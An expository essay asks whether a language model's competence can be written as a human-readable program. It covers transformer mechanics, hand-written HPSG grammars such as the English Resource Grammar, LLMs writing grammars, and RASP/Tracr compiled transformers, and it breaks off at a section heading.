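# Can a language model's competence be distilled into a human-readable program?

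## What would count as a readable program for language

A language model is a computer system that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. It writes sentences, stories and answers by repeatedly picking a likely piece and adding it to the text. Current language models are neural networks. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets their behaviour by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts a very large body of text well. In *Strange Minds*, Fleuret (2023) describes such a model as a simple program that becomes complex through training on enormous amounts of data.

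A language model's code can be simple. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small GPT (the family of models behind ChatGPT) in one file of plain Python that needs no outside library, with the comment "This file is the complete algorithm." A programmer can read the whole file and still not know why "hungry" makes "food" more likely later in a sentence, because that information is in the weights.

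A readable program for language would have the same ability as a language model, in a form that a person can follow. Linguists had a similar goal when they wrote grammars by hand, long before neural networks could produce a decent paragraph. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, try to recover the program from the weights. Whether either group has succeeded depends largely on what "the same ability" and "follow" mean.

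### From text to a probability

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. We can illustrate what it computes with a sentence from *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) that begins "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The text here has nine tokens, counting the comma. Eldan and Li's models use a list of 10,000. The model looks up each token's row in a table of learned numbers. If each row has 256 numbers, this table alone holds 2.56 million weights. The model then combines each row with information about the token's position, which produces a vector at each of the nine positions. This running vector is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it and adds to it.

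A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At the last position, "for", a head multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix to get a query vector q. With a second matrix it gets a key vector kⱼ at each position j up to and including "for". The weight on position j is then

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights sum to one, and together they make up the head's attention pattern. Two further matrices determine what the head copies from each position, and it adds the weighted sum to the stream at "for". If the weight on "hungry" is 0.7, most of what this head adds at "for" comes from "hungry".

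The other component, the MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, suppresses the negative results, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back. The intermediate numbers are its neurons. A hypothetical neuron might become active when the stream at "for" contains information from both "hungry" and "looking", and its output would make food words more likely. Finding the real ones is most of the work of interpretability.

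After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "for" by one more matrix to get a score for each of the 10,000 tokens, then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose "food" gets 0.4, "a" gets 0.25 and "an" gets 0.02. A short program around the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Cross-entropy measures how badly such probabilities fit real text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. If Jack's sentence continues with "food", the value for that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If it continues with "an", the value is 3.9. A model that gave equal probability to each of 10,000 tokens would score 9.2 on any text. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a cross-entropy of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the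 uncertainty of a fair choice among seven tokens. Lower is better for both. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce cross-entropy.

### What "competence" could mean

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge, which is subject to slips, distractions and limits of memory. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. The distinction between competence and performance is harder to make for a language model, because training fits the network to records of performance, including the slips.

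A program could match a model's competence in the narrow sense of producing grammatical sentences and telling them from ungrammatical ones. It could also predict ordinary text about as well as the model, as measured by cross-entropy. The most ambitious target is to match everything the model knows and can do, which for a large model includes chemistry, translation and a fair amount of law. These targets are very different, and readers can easily mistake a result about grammar for a result about the other two.

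Very small models already show the gap. Eldan and Li asked whether small models write badly because English is intrinsically complex or because the usual training corpora cover too much. Models of around 125 million weights, such as GPT-2 small, rarely stay coherent beyond a few words. To find out why, Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a child of three or four would understand. Left alone, these large models write much the same story repeatedly, so each request contained a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words, and a random selection of features such as a dialogue or a bad ending. Eldan and Li then trained models of 1 million to 33 million weights on the resulting corpus, TinyStories, typically in less than a day on a single graphics processor.

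The resulting models write fluent, childish English. In one test, Lily likes cats and dogs, asks her mother for a dog and is refused, and the prompt ends with "so instead she asked". A model with 33 million weights and four layers continued with "her dad for a cat". A model with 2.5 million weights had Lily ask her mother for a dog, and a one-layer model with 21 million weights wrote "her mom again". All three continuations are grammatical, but only the first takes account of both Lily's tastes and the refusal. In another test, a girl called Jane introduces herself to Alice and Jack and asks their names, and the one-layer model wrote a grammatical reply in which Jack says he is Jane.

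These are single examples. To measure more broadly, Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade completions of about 50 story openings for grammar, creativity and consistency, so the claim of fluency depends partly on another model's grades. They also report that the small models are easier to interpret than large ones, with clear attention patterns and neurons that respond to tokens sharing a role in the sentence. These findings are encouraging, but still far from a readable program.

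### A request for code that can talk

Lucius Bushnaq, whom *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has expressed the wish for a readable program plainly. In a post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page opened on the web forum LessWrong in July 2024, Bushnaq admits to not understanding how GPT-4 can talk, much as a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A description of every plate and cable would not help the scholar, who first needs the idea of a combustion engine. The equivalent for language would be a sketch of Python code that Bushnaq could write personally, "without a numeric optimizer as an intermediary, that would be able to talk".

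A numeric optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Without the clause about the optimiser, Karpathy's file would already satisfy the request, but Bushnaq wants the part that training currently supplies.

Several commenters doubted that a readable program for language exists. One thought that language models may have no key internal gears and no illuminating Python sketch. This commenter guessed that something close to the request exists but would disappoint, and that something tremendously complex might also exist that would illuminate anyone able to understand all of it. Another would settle for the principles by which GPT-4 talks, perhaps with a working machine for a toy language, since the full ability seems to contain too much structure to build from first principles.

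Another commenter asked how much loss in performance is acceptable, over how wide a range of GPT-4's abilities, and in how many lines of Python. The same person was highly skeptical that anyone today could produce a comprehensible sketch of GPT-4 that was not extremely long, and asked how hopeful one would be of doing the same for a clever human's brain. This is the strongest reply, because nothing in the original request rules out a program that only prints one of twenty stock sentences. Bushnaq had called worries about the trade-off between an explanation's completeness and its length premature. That is reasonable for someone looking for a first idea of how the model works, but it leaves no way to tell when the search is over.

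The most practical suggestion was to start with the TinyStories models, which are small enough that someone might list all their parts. The objection was that simple rules plus a lot of memorisation might reach the same cross-entropy, so the end product would be a heap of heuristics with little bearing on GPT-4. The reply was that this might be so, but GPT-4 and human minds might be heaps of heuristics too. One participant spent a morning sampling stories and thought that a full account of one of these models in Python, probably with many lookup tables, would make a decent research project. The one-layer model's stories kept names and topics from one paragraph to the next but not the plot. In one story, a boy called Caleb is eating an onion when Caleb appears with a magical lake. The two-layer model did better. A commenter with children put it at about the level of a rather small child, and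 would have started with three or four layers.

Nobody in the thread expected the result to be short. One person estimated that mechanically translating a TinyStories-sized model would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled code, and would have been glad to read even a representative sample.

### A yardstick, tried on "a" and "an"

The commenter's questions about loss and lines can be extended into five measures that apply to any proposed program:

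- Scope: which behaviour the program covers, and on what texts.
- Match: how often, or how closely, its outputs agree with the model's.
- Internal faithfulness: whether its steps are the network's own steps.
- Length: how many bits it takes to write down, tables included.
- Readability: whether a competent person can follow it and use it to predict what happens on new input.

English offers a small rule to try them on.

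```
def article(next_word):
    return "an" if next_word[0] in "aeiou" else "a"
```

The two lines of Python only choose between "a" and "an" when the following word is already known. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to choose the article before the noun is written. After "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for", the right probabilities for "a" and "an" depend on how likely Jack is to want a snack, a sandwich or an apple. To predict the article, a program has to predict the noun, which the two lines of Python cannot do.

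Within its scope, the rule usually matches good usage. It fails on "hour", "honest" and "unicorn" because it checks the next word's spelling, when the correct article depends on its sound. A list of exceptions fixes this. The rule also assigns all the probability to one article, so if it is scored by cross-entropy, the first "an hour" in a text gives a loss of −ln 0, which is infinite. Any program meant to predict text must therefore leave some probability for the cases it gets wrong.

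Match is also easy to overstate, and Bushnaq has a complaint about this elsewhere on the same page. It concerns sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. To test one, researchers put the rewritten vectors back into the model and measure cross-entropy again. They often report the "loss recovered":

1 − (L_replaced − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original)

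Ablation means removing a component, or fixing its output, to see what the model loses. In this formula the ablated component is the entire residual stream at one point, which wrecks the model and makes the denominator very large. One commenter gave plausible cross-entropies of 2 for the original, 3 with the replacement and 13 after ablation. The score is then 91 percent, even though perplexity has risen from about 7 to 20. Bushnaq would rather measure how much training compute a model would need to reach the degraded cross-entropy. On that scale a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because later improvements take more compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of, a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, kept about a tenth of the original's performance. Another commenter agreed in principle but warned that the right scaling curve for such a conversion is usually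 hard to find.

The article rule does poorly on internal faithfulness. The code checks the first letter of a word, but a transformer receives no letters. "Unicorn", if it is a single token, arrives as an entry number in a list, and any information the network has about the word's spelling or sound must have been stored in its weights during training. The network might have learned something like a vowel feature shared by many nouns, or a separate association for each noun, and the outputs could be identical. Ablation can help to tell these apart. If removing one neuron stops the network from producing "an" before every vowel-initial noun and changes nothing else in the text, a shared feature looks likely. Even so, a close match in outputs is weak evidence about how the network works internally. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that one might destroy 95 percent of GPT-4's circuits,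 the small sub-networks behind particular behaviours, and still get many of the most common predictions roughly right.

The rule takes two lines plus the exceptions. The brute-force alternative is a table with one bit per word, which takes under 200 bytes for the 1,500 basic words of TinyStories. The difference in length hardly matters at this size, but it matters more for a whole model. One of Bushnaq's commenters argued that short code is not enough in any case, because the explanation of what the code does on actual data has to be compressed as well.

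Both versions are readable, though the table would not help with a word it doesn't contain. A perfect match is easy to get if the program doesn't have to be readable, since the network's own coordinates already give a perfect reconstruction, as Bushnaq remarks about sparse autoencoders. The hundreds of megabytes of tangled code in the thread's estimate would fall somewhere between these extremes. A patient reader could follow any single line of it but would still struggle to predict what the program will write after "Jack was hungry".

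## Grammars written by hand

The English Resource Grammar (ERG) is the most complete grammar of English that linguists have written by hand. It is a precision grammar, which means that it should accept the well-formed sentences of a language and reject everything else. Development began at Stanford in 1993. Flickinger (2024), in *Implementing a theory at scale*, traces the grammar to Verbmobil, a speech translation system that needed to parse and generate fairly short sentences.

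The 2025 release has 298 types of syntactic rule, 100 lexical rules (which handle plurals, verb endings and the like), 1,398 lexical types and 44,366 lexical entries, according to *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites the grammar's documentation for the claim that it parses 94 percent of reasonably well-edited English. No other implemented grammar, in any language or theory, covers as much naturally occurring text.

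### Types, features and unification

The ERG implements Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar (HPSG), a theory of syntax that Carl Pollard and Ivan Sag set out in a 1994 book. HPSG describes each word and phrase with a feature structure, a list of features and their values. A much simplified one for "barks" might look like this:

```
HEAD      verb
SUBJECT   noun phrase, third person singular
COMPS     none
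```

COMPS lists the complements, the phrases that a word needs to complete it. "Chases" would have a noun phrase there.

Every feature structure has a type, and the types form a hierarchy in which each inherits the constraints of the types above it. A grammarian can therefore state a fact once and have it apply to all verbs. The entry for a new intransitive verb needs little more than its spelling, its lexical type and a label for its meaning. A word with two patterns of use gets two entries. The ERG has one entry for ordinary uses of "law" and another for "law" followed by a clause, as in "there is a law that ...".

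Unification combines two feature structures into one that satisfies the constraints in both, or fails if they conflict. "Third person" unifies with "singular" to give "third person singular", but "singular" and "plural" do not unify. In *Grammar Assistance Using Syntactic Structures (GAUSS)*, Zamaraeva, Allegue and colleagues (2024) give the example of a learner of Spanish who writes "personas famosos" for "famous people". The noun is feminine and the adjective is masculine, so the rule that joins them fails and the phrase gets no analysis.

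Their project is also a good test of readability, because it required people to change a large grammar. The Spanish Resource Grammar has 226 phrasal types and 54,510 words in its lexicon. To recognise learners' gender mistakes, the team added 40 short entries that let a noun or adjective count as either gender and that flag any sentence using them. The original grammar already accepted some of these mistakes. The team traced the problem to four syntactic types that lacked an agreement constraint, and added the constraint.

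### Parsing "The dog barks"

The grammar does nothing until a separate program, the parser, applies it to a sentence. Simplified, and with the ERG's own rule names, the parse of "The dog barks" goes like this:

1. The parser looks up each word. "The" is a determiner and "dog" a singular noun. "Barks" could be a third-person singular verb or a plural noun, so the parser keeps both.
2. The rule `sp-hd_n_c` joins a specifier to a noun. "Dog" needs a determiner, "the" is one, and the result is a third-person singular noun phrase.
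3. The rule `sb-hd_mc_c` joins a subject to the head of a main clause. The verb "barks" requires a third-person singular subject, which unifies with "the dog". The clause covers all three words and needs nothing more, so the parser accepts it.

If "the dog" is replaced with "the dogs", step 3 fails because the subject is plural. As the parser builds each phrase, it also builds a representation of its meaning, in this case a barking event in which the dog does the barking.

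The parser then keeps searching, since it looks for every analysis. The rule `n-hdn_cpd_c`, which makes compounds such as "guard dog", can combine "dog" with the noun "barks". Adding "the" gives a noun phrase, which the ERG accepts as a fragment, so "the dog barks" has at least two readings (Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2023, *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Parsing*).

The number of possible analyses grows roughly exponentially with sentence length. In *The ERG at MRP 2019*, Oepen and Flickinger (2019) mention hundreds or thousands of candidate trees for a sentence. *Developing and Evaluating a Probabilistic LR Parser of Part-of-Speech and Punctuation Labels*, a 1995 paper on a different and cruder grammar, found that the number grew by an average factor of 1.256 per word. At that rate, a 20-word sentence has about 95 analyses and a 40-word sentence has about 9,100.

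### Choosing among the trees

The ERG uses a statistical model to choose the tree the writer meant, since its rules do not determine this. Researchers train the model on the Redwoods treebank, a collection of sentences for which a person has picked the intended analysis. A thousand trees are too many to compare by eye, so the annotation tool presents single contrasts, such as whether "crop" is a noun or a verb in the sentence, and each choice the annotator makes eliminates many trees. By 2023 the treebank had 105,155 sentences.

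The model gives a probability to each tree t that the grammar allows for a sentence s:

P(t | s) = exp(w·f(t)) / Σ exp(w·f(t′))

Here f(t) is a list of counts, such as how often particular rules occur together in the tree, and w is a list of learned weights. The sum runs over all the trees t′ for the same sentence. If the clause reading of "The dog barks" scores 4 and the noun phrase reading scores 1, the clause reading has a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 95 percent. Training uses the rejected trees as well as the chosen ones. So the best hand-written program for English also depends on a numeric optimiser, which Bushnaq wanted to do without.

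For the 2023 release, Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez report that the grammar found some structure for 96.96 percent of the treebank's sentences and a correct one for 93.77 percent. A sentence counts towards the second figure if a person could find the right tree among the candidates, even if the program did not put it first.

The parser ranks the intended analysis first much less often. On 7,918 test sentences, its top-ranked analysis matched the intended meaning exactly 33 percent of the time, averaged over seven kinds of text. The figure was 55 percent for transcribed phone conversations and 13 percent for the *Wall Street Journal*. Much of the shortfall comes from sentences that the parser never finished. It could use about 1.2 gigabytes of memory to build the analyses, and parsing every sentence would have taken at least 54 gigabytes and up to several minutes per sentence. A more lenient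 score gives credit for each correct relation between words. By that measure, 92 percent of the relations the parser produced were correct (precision), and it found 65 percent of the relations it should have found (recall).

Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez improved on this by putting a neural network in front of the grammar. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, to predict each word's lexical type so that the parser could discard the others. Parsing became about three times faster, and exact matches rose to 42 percent. The network predicted about 96 percent of the types correctly, but a single wrong type usually ruins the parse of the whole sentence. If errors were independent, only 44 percent of 20-word sentences would have no wrong types. The team therefore exempted from filtering 15 types that BERT often got wrong. Their most accurate version of the system combines a readable grammar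 with an unreadable filter before it and a table of learned weights after it.

### From grammar to prediction

None of this gives the probability of a next word. The ranking formula divides by a sum over the trees of one sentence, so the probabilities of the trees for "The dog barks" add up to one, as do those for any absurd sentence that the grammar accepts. The formula therefore ranks the readings of a single sentence and cannot be used to compare the probabilities of different sentences.

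To predict text, a grammar needs a probability for each whole sentence. The probability of the next word is the total probability of all sentences that begin with the text so far plus that word, divided by the total probability of all sentences that begin with the text so far. Speech researchers tried this in the 1990s with simpler grammars. Jurafsky, Wooters and colleagues, in *Using a Stochastic Context-Free Grammar as a Language Model for Speech Recognition* (1995), attached learned probabilities to the rules of a grammar that covered only a tiny part of English, questions about restaurants with a vocabulary of about 1,300 words. Their recogniser got 29.6 percent of words wrong with the grammar, against 34.6 percent with a model that predicted each word from the one before. A mixture of the two did slightly better still.

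Knowing what is grammatical also helps less with prediction than one might expect. Suppose a perfect grammar rules out nine in ten of a vocabulary's 10,000 words at every position and treats the remaining words as equally likely. Cross-entropy then falls by ln 10, or 2.3, from 9.2 to 6.9. By comparison, the hypothetical model in the earlier example had a loss of only 0.92 on "food".

The missing information is mostly about meaning and the world. After "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for", the ERG allows "food", "Portugal" and "a theorem" equally. Its lexicon records that "look for" takes a noun phrase and that "food" can head one, but nothing that connects hunger with food. The ERG is an impressive program for competence in the narrow, grammatical sense, but on its own it is hardly a language model.

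### Parsing what language models write

A grammar can still describe the sentences that a language model produces. In 2018, *Evaluating Syntactic Properties of Seq2seq Output with a Broad Coverage HPSG* applied the ERG to the output of a neural translation system. Its authors then had to judge the unparseable sentences by hand, because a parse can also fail due to a flaw in the grammar or the 60-second time limit.

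Zamaraeva and colleagues applied the method to six large language models: four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion weights, and one model each from the Falcon and Mistral families. They took opening paragraphs that *The New York Times* published between October 2023 and January 2024, after all six models had been released. Each model had continued the text from the headline and the first three words of the paragraph. The researchers parsed both the newspaper's paragraphs and the models' versions with the ERG and counted which rules and lexical types occurred.

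The combined texts used 289 of the 298 types of syntactic rule, and the models used these rules in nearly the same proportions as the journalists. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, each model scored at least 0.995 against the *Times*, while human-written Wikipedia text scored 0.983. The journalists' choice of constructions was slightly more varied, and this difference was statistically reliable. No difference in a single rule remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Individual journalists differed from one another more than they differed from a model.

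*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with *Times* articles from February to May 2025 and six later models, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Its parsing statistics for both generations of models are the most direct evidence on whether a model's output falls within the grammar.

| Text | Sentences parsed | Mean length in tokens | Over the resource limits |
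|---|---|---|---|
| *Times*, 2023–24 | 93.4% | 22.3 | 4.3% |
| Six earlier models | 96.4–97.7% | 18.2–19.4 | 1.1–1.8% |
| *Times*, 2025 | 94.8% | 22.2 | 2.6% |
| Six later models | 97.9–98.5% | 25.6–29.9 | 0.2–0.9% |

The ERG covers the models' English better than the journalists'. This gap appears within each period, which is the fair comparison because the parser had more memory for the 2025 texts. Part of the gap comes from sentences that exceeded the parser's limits. If all of these went unparsed, the grammar itself failed on roughly 2.5 percent of the journalists' sentences and on 1.1 to 1.3 percent of the later models'.

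Shorter sentences cannot explain the later models' results, because these models wrote longer sentences than the journalists did. About a third of the sentences in the *Times* had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with at most 4 percent of the later models' sentences. The later models also used a narrower range of constructions and lexical types than the earlier models did. Gude and colleagues suspect that the cause is instruction tuning, additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, although the later models also differ from the earlier ones in other ways.

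Parsing a sentence is a modest achievement, because the grammar only has to find some structure for it, not necessarily the correct one. Still, a few hundred readable rules and a large dictionary can describe the form of nearly everything these models wrote in one genre. The results do not show whether the networks contain anything like those rules.

### Asking a language model for the rules

If a language model knows a language's grammar, we could ask it to write the grammar down. In *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?*, Lam (2026) tried this in August 2026 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, and GPT-5.4, the company's frontier model at the time. The main language was Cantonese, with English for comparison.

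Lam used Lexical-Functional Grammar (LFG), a relative of HPSG that keeps two descriptions of each sentence. The c-structure is a tree of words and phrases in order. The f-structure records grammatical functions such as subject and object, and equations in the rules connect the two. In "The farmer's daughter promised to repair the tractor", the daughter is the subject of "promise" and also the understood subject of "repair". The grammar expresses this in one line:

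(^SUBJ) = (^XCOMP SUBJ)

The arrow-like sign refers to the f-structure of "promise", and XCOMP is the embedded clause. The equation makes the two subjects the same.

Each prompt included a toy English grammar as an example of the notation. In one experiment, the language models wrote a separate grammar for each of 50 sentences. In a harder experiment, each grammar had to handle three sentences of increasing complexity. The models saw either the sentences alone or the correct f-structures for them. Lam then measured the share of rules that were formally accurate and rated the quality of the resulting analyses from 1 (bad) to 4 (excellent). The table gives the average quality and the rule accuracy for Cantonese.

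| Grammar for | Model | From sentences | From f-structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | gpt-oss-120b | 1.70, 72% | 2.02, 75% |
| One sentence | GPT-5.4 | 2.26, 84% | 2.88, 90% |
| Three sentences | gpt-oss-120b | 1.10, 73% | 1.90, 76% |
| Three sentences | GPT-5.4 | 2.00, 86% | 2.50, 88% |

Rule accuracy hardly changed when a grammar had to cover three sentences instead of one, but grammar quality fell in every condition. The models wrote individual rules well enough but failed to make them work together, and neither produced an excellent grammar for three sentences. English was somewhat easier. Given only the sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 2.54 for one sentence and 2.40 for three.

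The Cantonese passive is a clear example. Lam's own grammar treats the passive marker as a verb with a subject, an object and an embedded clause. For "The tree was cut down by someone", one equation identifies the tree with the object of "cut", and another identifies the person with the subject of "cut". When shown the correct f-structure, both models gave the marker its three slots, but neither produced the two equations, which the analysis needs to determine who cut what.

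These grammars are tiny compared with the ERG, and the harder experiment had only ten sets of sentences. Lam also did not attempt end-to-end development, in which a model could run its grammar through the parser, inspect the failures and revise. Grammarians rely on this process, so the scores probably understate what a model with the right tools could do. Still, they indicate that producing grammatical sentences is a different skill from writing a working grammar.

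### Why hand-written grammars lost ground

Most language technology abandoned grammars like the English Resource Grammar (ERG) for systems that learn from data. One explanation is that language is hard to reduce to compact rules, so grammarians would always have found more exceptions. The release notes from DELPH-IN, the consortium that maintains the ERG, give this some support. The grammar did not cover "too tall a building" or "Were we to visit Paris, we would be happy" until 2011. In 2013 the Sherlock Holmes stories prompted a rule for "He arrived a hero and departed a villain". Any fluent reader understands these at once, but the grammar still lacked them after almost two decades of work.

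Yet coverage kept rising. In the mid-1990s, another hand-written grammar, XTAG, found at least one parse for 41 percent of 18,730 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, according to *Heuristics and Parse Ranking*, and for 88 percent of a collection of simpler sentences. The ERG now parses well over 90 percent of newspaper text with 298 types of syntactic rule. Most of its bulk is in the lexicon, which grew from about 35,000 entries in the version used for the 2018 translation study to over 44,000. On this evidence, English syntax looks fairly compact, unlike its vocabulary.

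The rival explanation is that the obstacles were disambiguation and labour. By 1994, researchers had separated the problem of generating candidate parses from the problem of choosing the right one. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* reports that, for one grammar of that time, the candidates included the right parse for 90 percent of sentences of 7 to 17 words, and it measures the choice of the most likely parse separately. Better rules alone could not close the gap between the two measurements, because a grammar with wider coverage also tends to produce more wrong parses. Choosing well requires statistics about words and situations, and once a system has to learn those from data, its designers have a reason to let it learn the structure too.

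Oepen and Flickinger estimate that the ERG and its treebank took more than thirty person-years of work between 1993 and 2019. They also report how the ERG did in a 2019 competition to convert sentences into graphs of their meaning. On one type of graph it scored 96.1 percent, and the best of the purely data-driven systems they compare it with scored 95.5. On another type the scores were 95.2 and 94.5. Some of the learned systems did better on the links between words. Oepen and Flickinger, who had spent decades on the grammar, wrote that they were impressed. The comparison favours the learned systems in one respect, because they were trained on annotations that came from the ERG.

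On balance, the evidence suggests that hand-written syntax lost because disambiguation was difficult and the grammars took so much labour to write. The claim that language resists compact rules is much stronger when it includes word meaning and world knowledge, which the ERG's developers never tried to write down in full.

### Whether a trained model is a theory of language

Some researchers conclude from the success of learned systems that large language models are themselves theories of language. In *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argues that they are better theories than generative linguistics has produced, because they are precise, run on a computer, and make predictions about any sentence. He adds that they learn grammar from text without the inborn grammatical principles that Chomsky thought necessary.

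The linguist Stefan Müller, who builds HPSG grammars for several languages, replied that such models are "no linguistic theory at all", the last of three options in his paper's title, after "the best linguistic theory" and "a wrong linguistic theory". The standard behind HPSG helps to explain why. According to *The evolution of HPSG* (Flickinger, Pollard and Wasow, 2024), its founders wanted grammars that were linguistically motivated, formally explicit and computationally tractable. A trained transformer is tractable, and explicit down to the last weight, but a linguist cannot trace its rating of "the dogs barks" to a statement about agreement, as one can with the ERG.

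Piantadosi's complaint about vague theories does not apply to the ERG, which runs on a computer and definitively accepts or rejects new sentences. His argument about learning is harder to answer, because a grammar that experts wrote over thirty years is no evidence about how anyone acquires one. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a theory. Language models are much better theories if prediction is the only requirement, since the ERG assigns no probabilities to text. But if a theory must also state generalisations that people can check and correct one at a time, a model's weights do not qualify, although a readable program recovered from them might.

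## Programs compiled into transformers

A programmer can write an algorithm in a few readable lines and compile it, which means translating it into the weights of a transformer that then carries out exactly those steps. Because the program is written first, nobody has to guess what the network is doing. A compiled model proves that a transformer can implement a readable program, but not that training ever produces one or that a readable program for English exists.

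### RASP

Most of this work uses RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the language, which was designed so that every operation corresponds to some part of a transformer. A RASP program builds new sequences from existing ones, all the same length as the input.

| RASP | Effect | Transformer part |
|---|---|---|
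| `tokens`, `indices` | the input and its positions (0, 1, 2, ...) | the vectors that enter the first layer |
| elementwise operations | change the value at each position separately | MLP |
| `select` | marks which positions feed into each position | attention pattern |
| `aggregate` | averages the values at the marked positions | what an attention head adds to the residual stream |
| `selector_width` | counts the marked positions | one or two attention heads and an MLP |

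This three-line program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line compares every pair of positions and produces a table of ones and zeros, called a selector:

```
         x  a  c  x
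at x     1  0  0  0
at a     1  1  0  0
at c     1  1  1  0
at x     1  1  1  1
```

Each row belongs to one position and marks that position and everything before it. The last line averages `is_x` over the marked positions in each row. At "c" the average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3, and the full output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Counting works similarly. The selector `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks, for each token, every position with the same token. On "hello", each row for "l" contains two ones and every other row contains one, so `selector_width` returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

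RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues still wrote programs for sorting, simple logical inference and checking nested brackets, a common stand-in for nested clauses. With one type of bracket, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The text is balanced if the difference never falls below zero and ends at zero. With several types, the program must also match each closing bracket to its opening bracket, which it does with a fixed number of layers and heads, however many types there are.

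### From code to weights

Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but their tool did not produce weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that does. It handles the program above in six steps:

1. Tracr traces the code into a graph that shows which variables depend on which. `is_x` depends on the tokens, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and the positions.
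2. It lists the values each variable can take. The lists are finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
3. It turns each operation into a separate block. `is_x` becomes an MLP, and the `select` and `aggregate` lines together become an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after everything it depends on. Attention and MLP layers alternate, starting with attention. The first attention layer therefore does nothing, the first MLP computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes `frac_prevs`, and the last MLP does nothing.
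5. It gives each variable its own subspace, a set of dimensions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. The stream here has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input tokens, the positions and a few constants, and `is_x` and `frac_prevs` have one each.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

A categorical variable, such as the token, gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and zeros elsewhere. A numerical variable gets a single dimension. MLPs with categorical inputs and outputs work as lookup tables, while MLPs with numerical inputs and outputs approximate the function with short straight segments.

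The attention head has to reproduce the selector using attention weights. Tracr sets the query and key matrices so that each marked pair scores 100 and every other pair scores 0. At "c", the scores for the four letters are 100, 100, 100 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of one third for each of the first three letters and practically zero for the last, which gives the average that `aggregate` requires. Attention weights must sum to one even when a row of the selector is empty, so Tracr puts a special token at the start of every input. This token scores 50, so it receives the attention only when the row has no marked pairs.

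Tracr also uses the starting token to compute `selector_width`, the number of positions a selector marks. The attention head always includes this token and averages a value that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If the selector marks w positions, the head outputs x = 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP recovers w = 1/x − 1. For an "l" in "hello", x is 1/3 and w is 2.

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, after rewriting a few to avoid features that Tracr lacks. Compiling a model from a program guarantees that the program is internally faithful to the model.

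### Compressing a compiled model

Most of a compiled model's weights are zero, unlike a trained model's, and each variable has its own labelled dimensions. Trained networks seem to store many more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

Lindner and colleagues tested how a compiled model changes under such pressure by compressing its residual stream into fewer dimensions. They added a single matrix that translates between the original stream and the smaller one whenever a layer reads or writes. They trained only this matrix, using gradient descent, and froze the rest of the model. The training penalised wrong outputs and any difference between the compressed and original models' outputs at each layer.

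The `frac_prevs` model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. In an eight-dimensional version, the input "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept separate dimensions. The inputs "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, since the program only checks whether a token is "x". The directions for the positions overlapped. Those for "x" and `is_x` also overlapped somewhat, probably because the two carry nearly the same information.

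A sorting program counts how many numbers are smaller than each number in the input and uses the count as that number's new position. For 3, 1, 2 the counts are 2, 0, 1. The compiled model has a separate dimension for each possible target position. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the compiled model, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The compressed model seems to have replaced the separate dimensions with a single number that encodes the position.

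A reader of the source code would still predict the compressed model's answers correctly, but would be wrong about how it stores a central variable. This happened even though training could change only one matrix and penalised departures from the original. Training from random weights is far less constrained, so it seems likely to depart further from whatever program a person would have written.

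### A compiled parser

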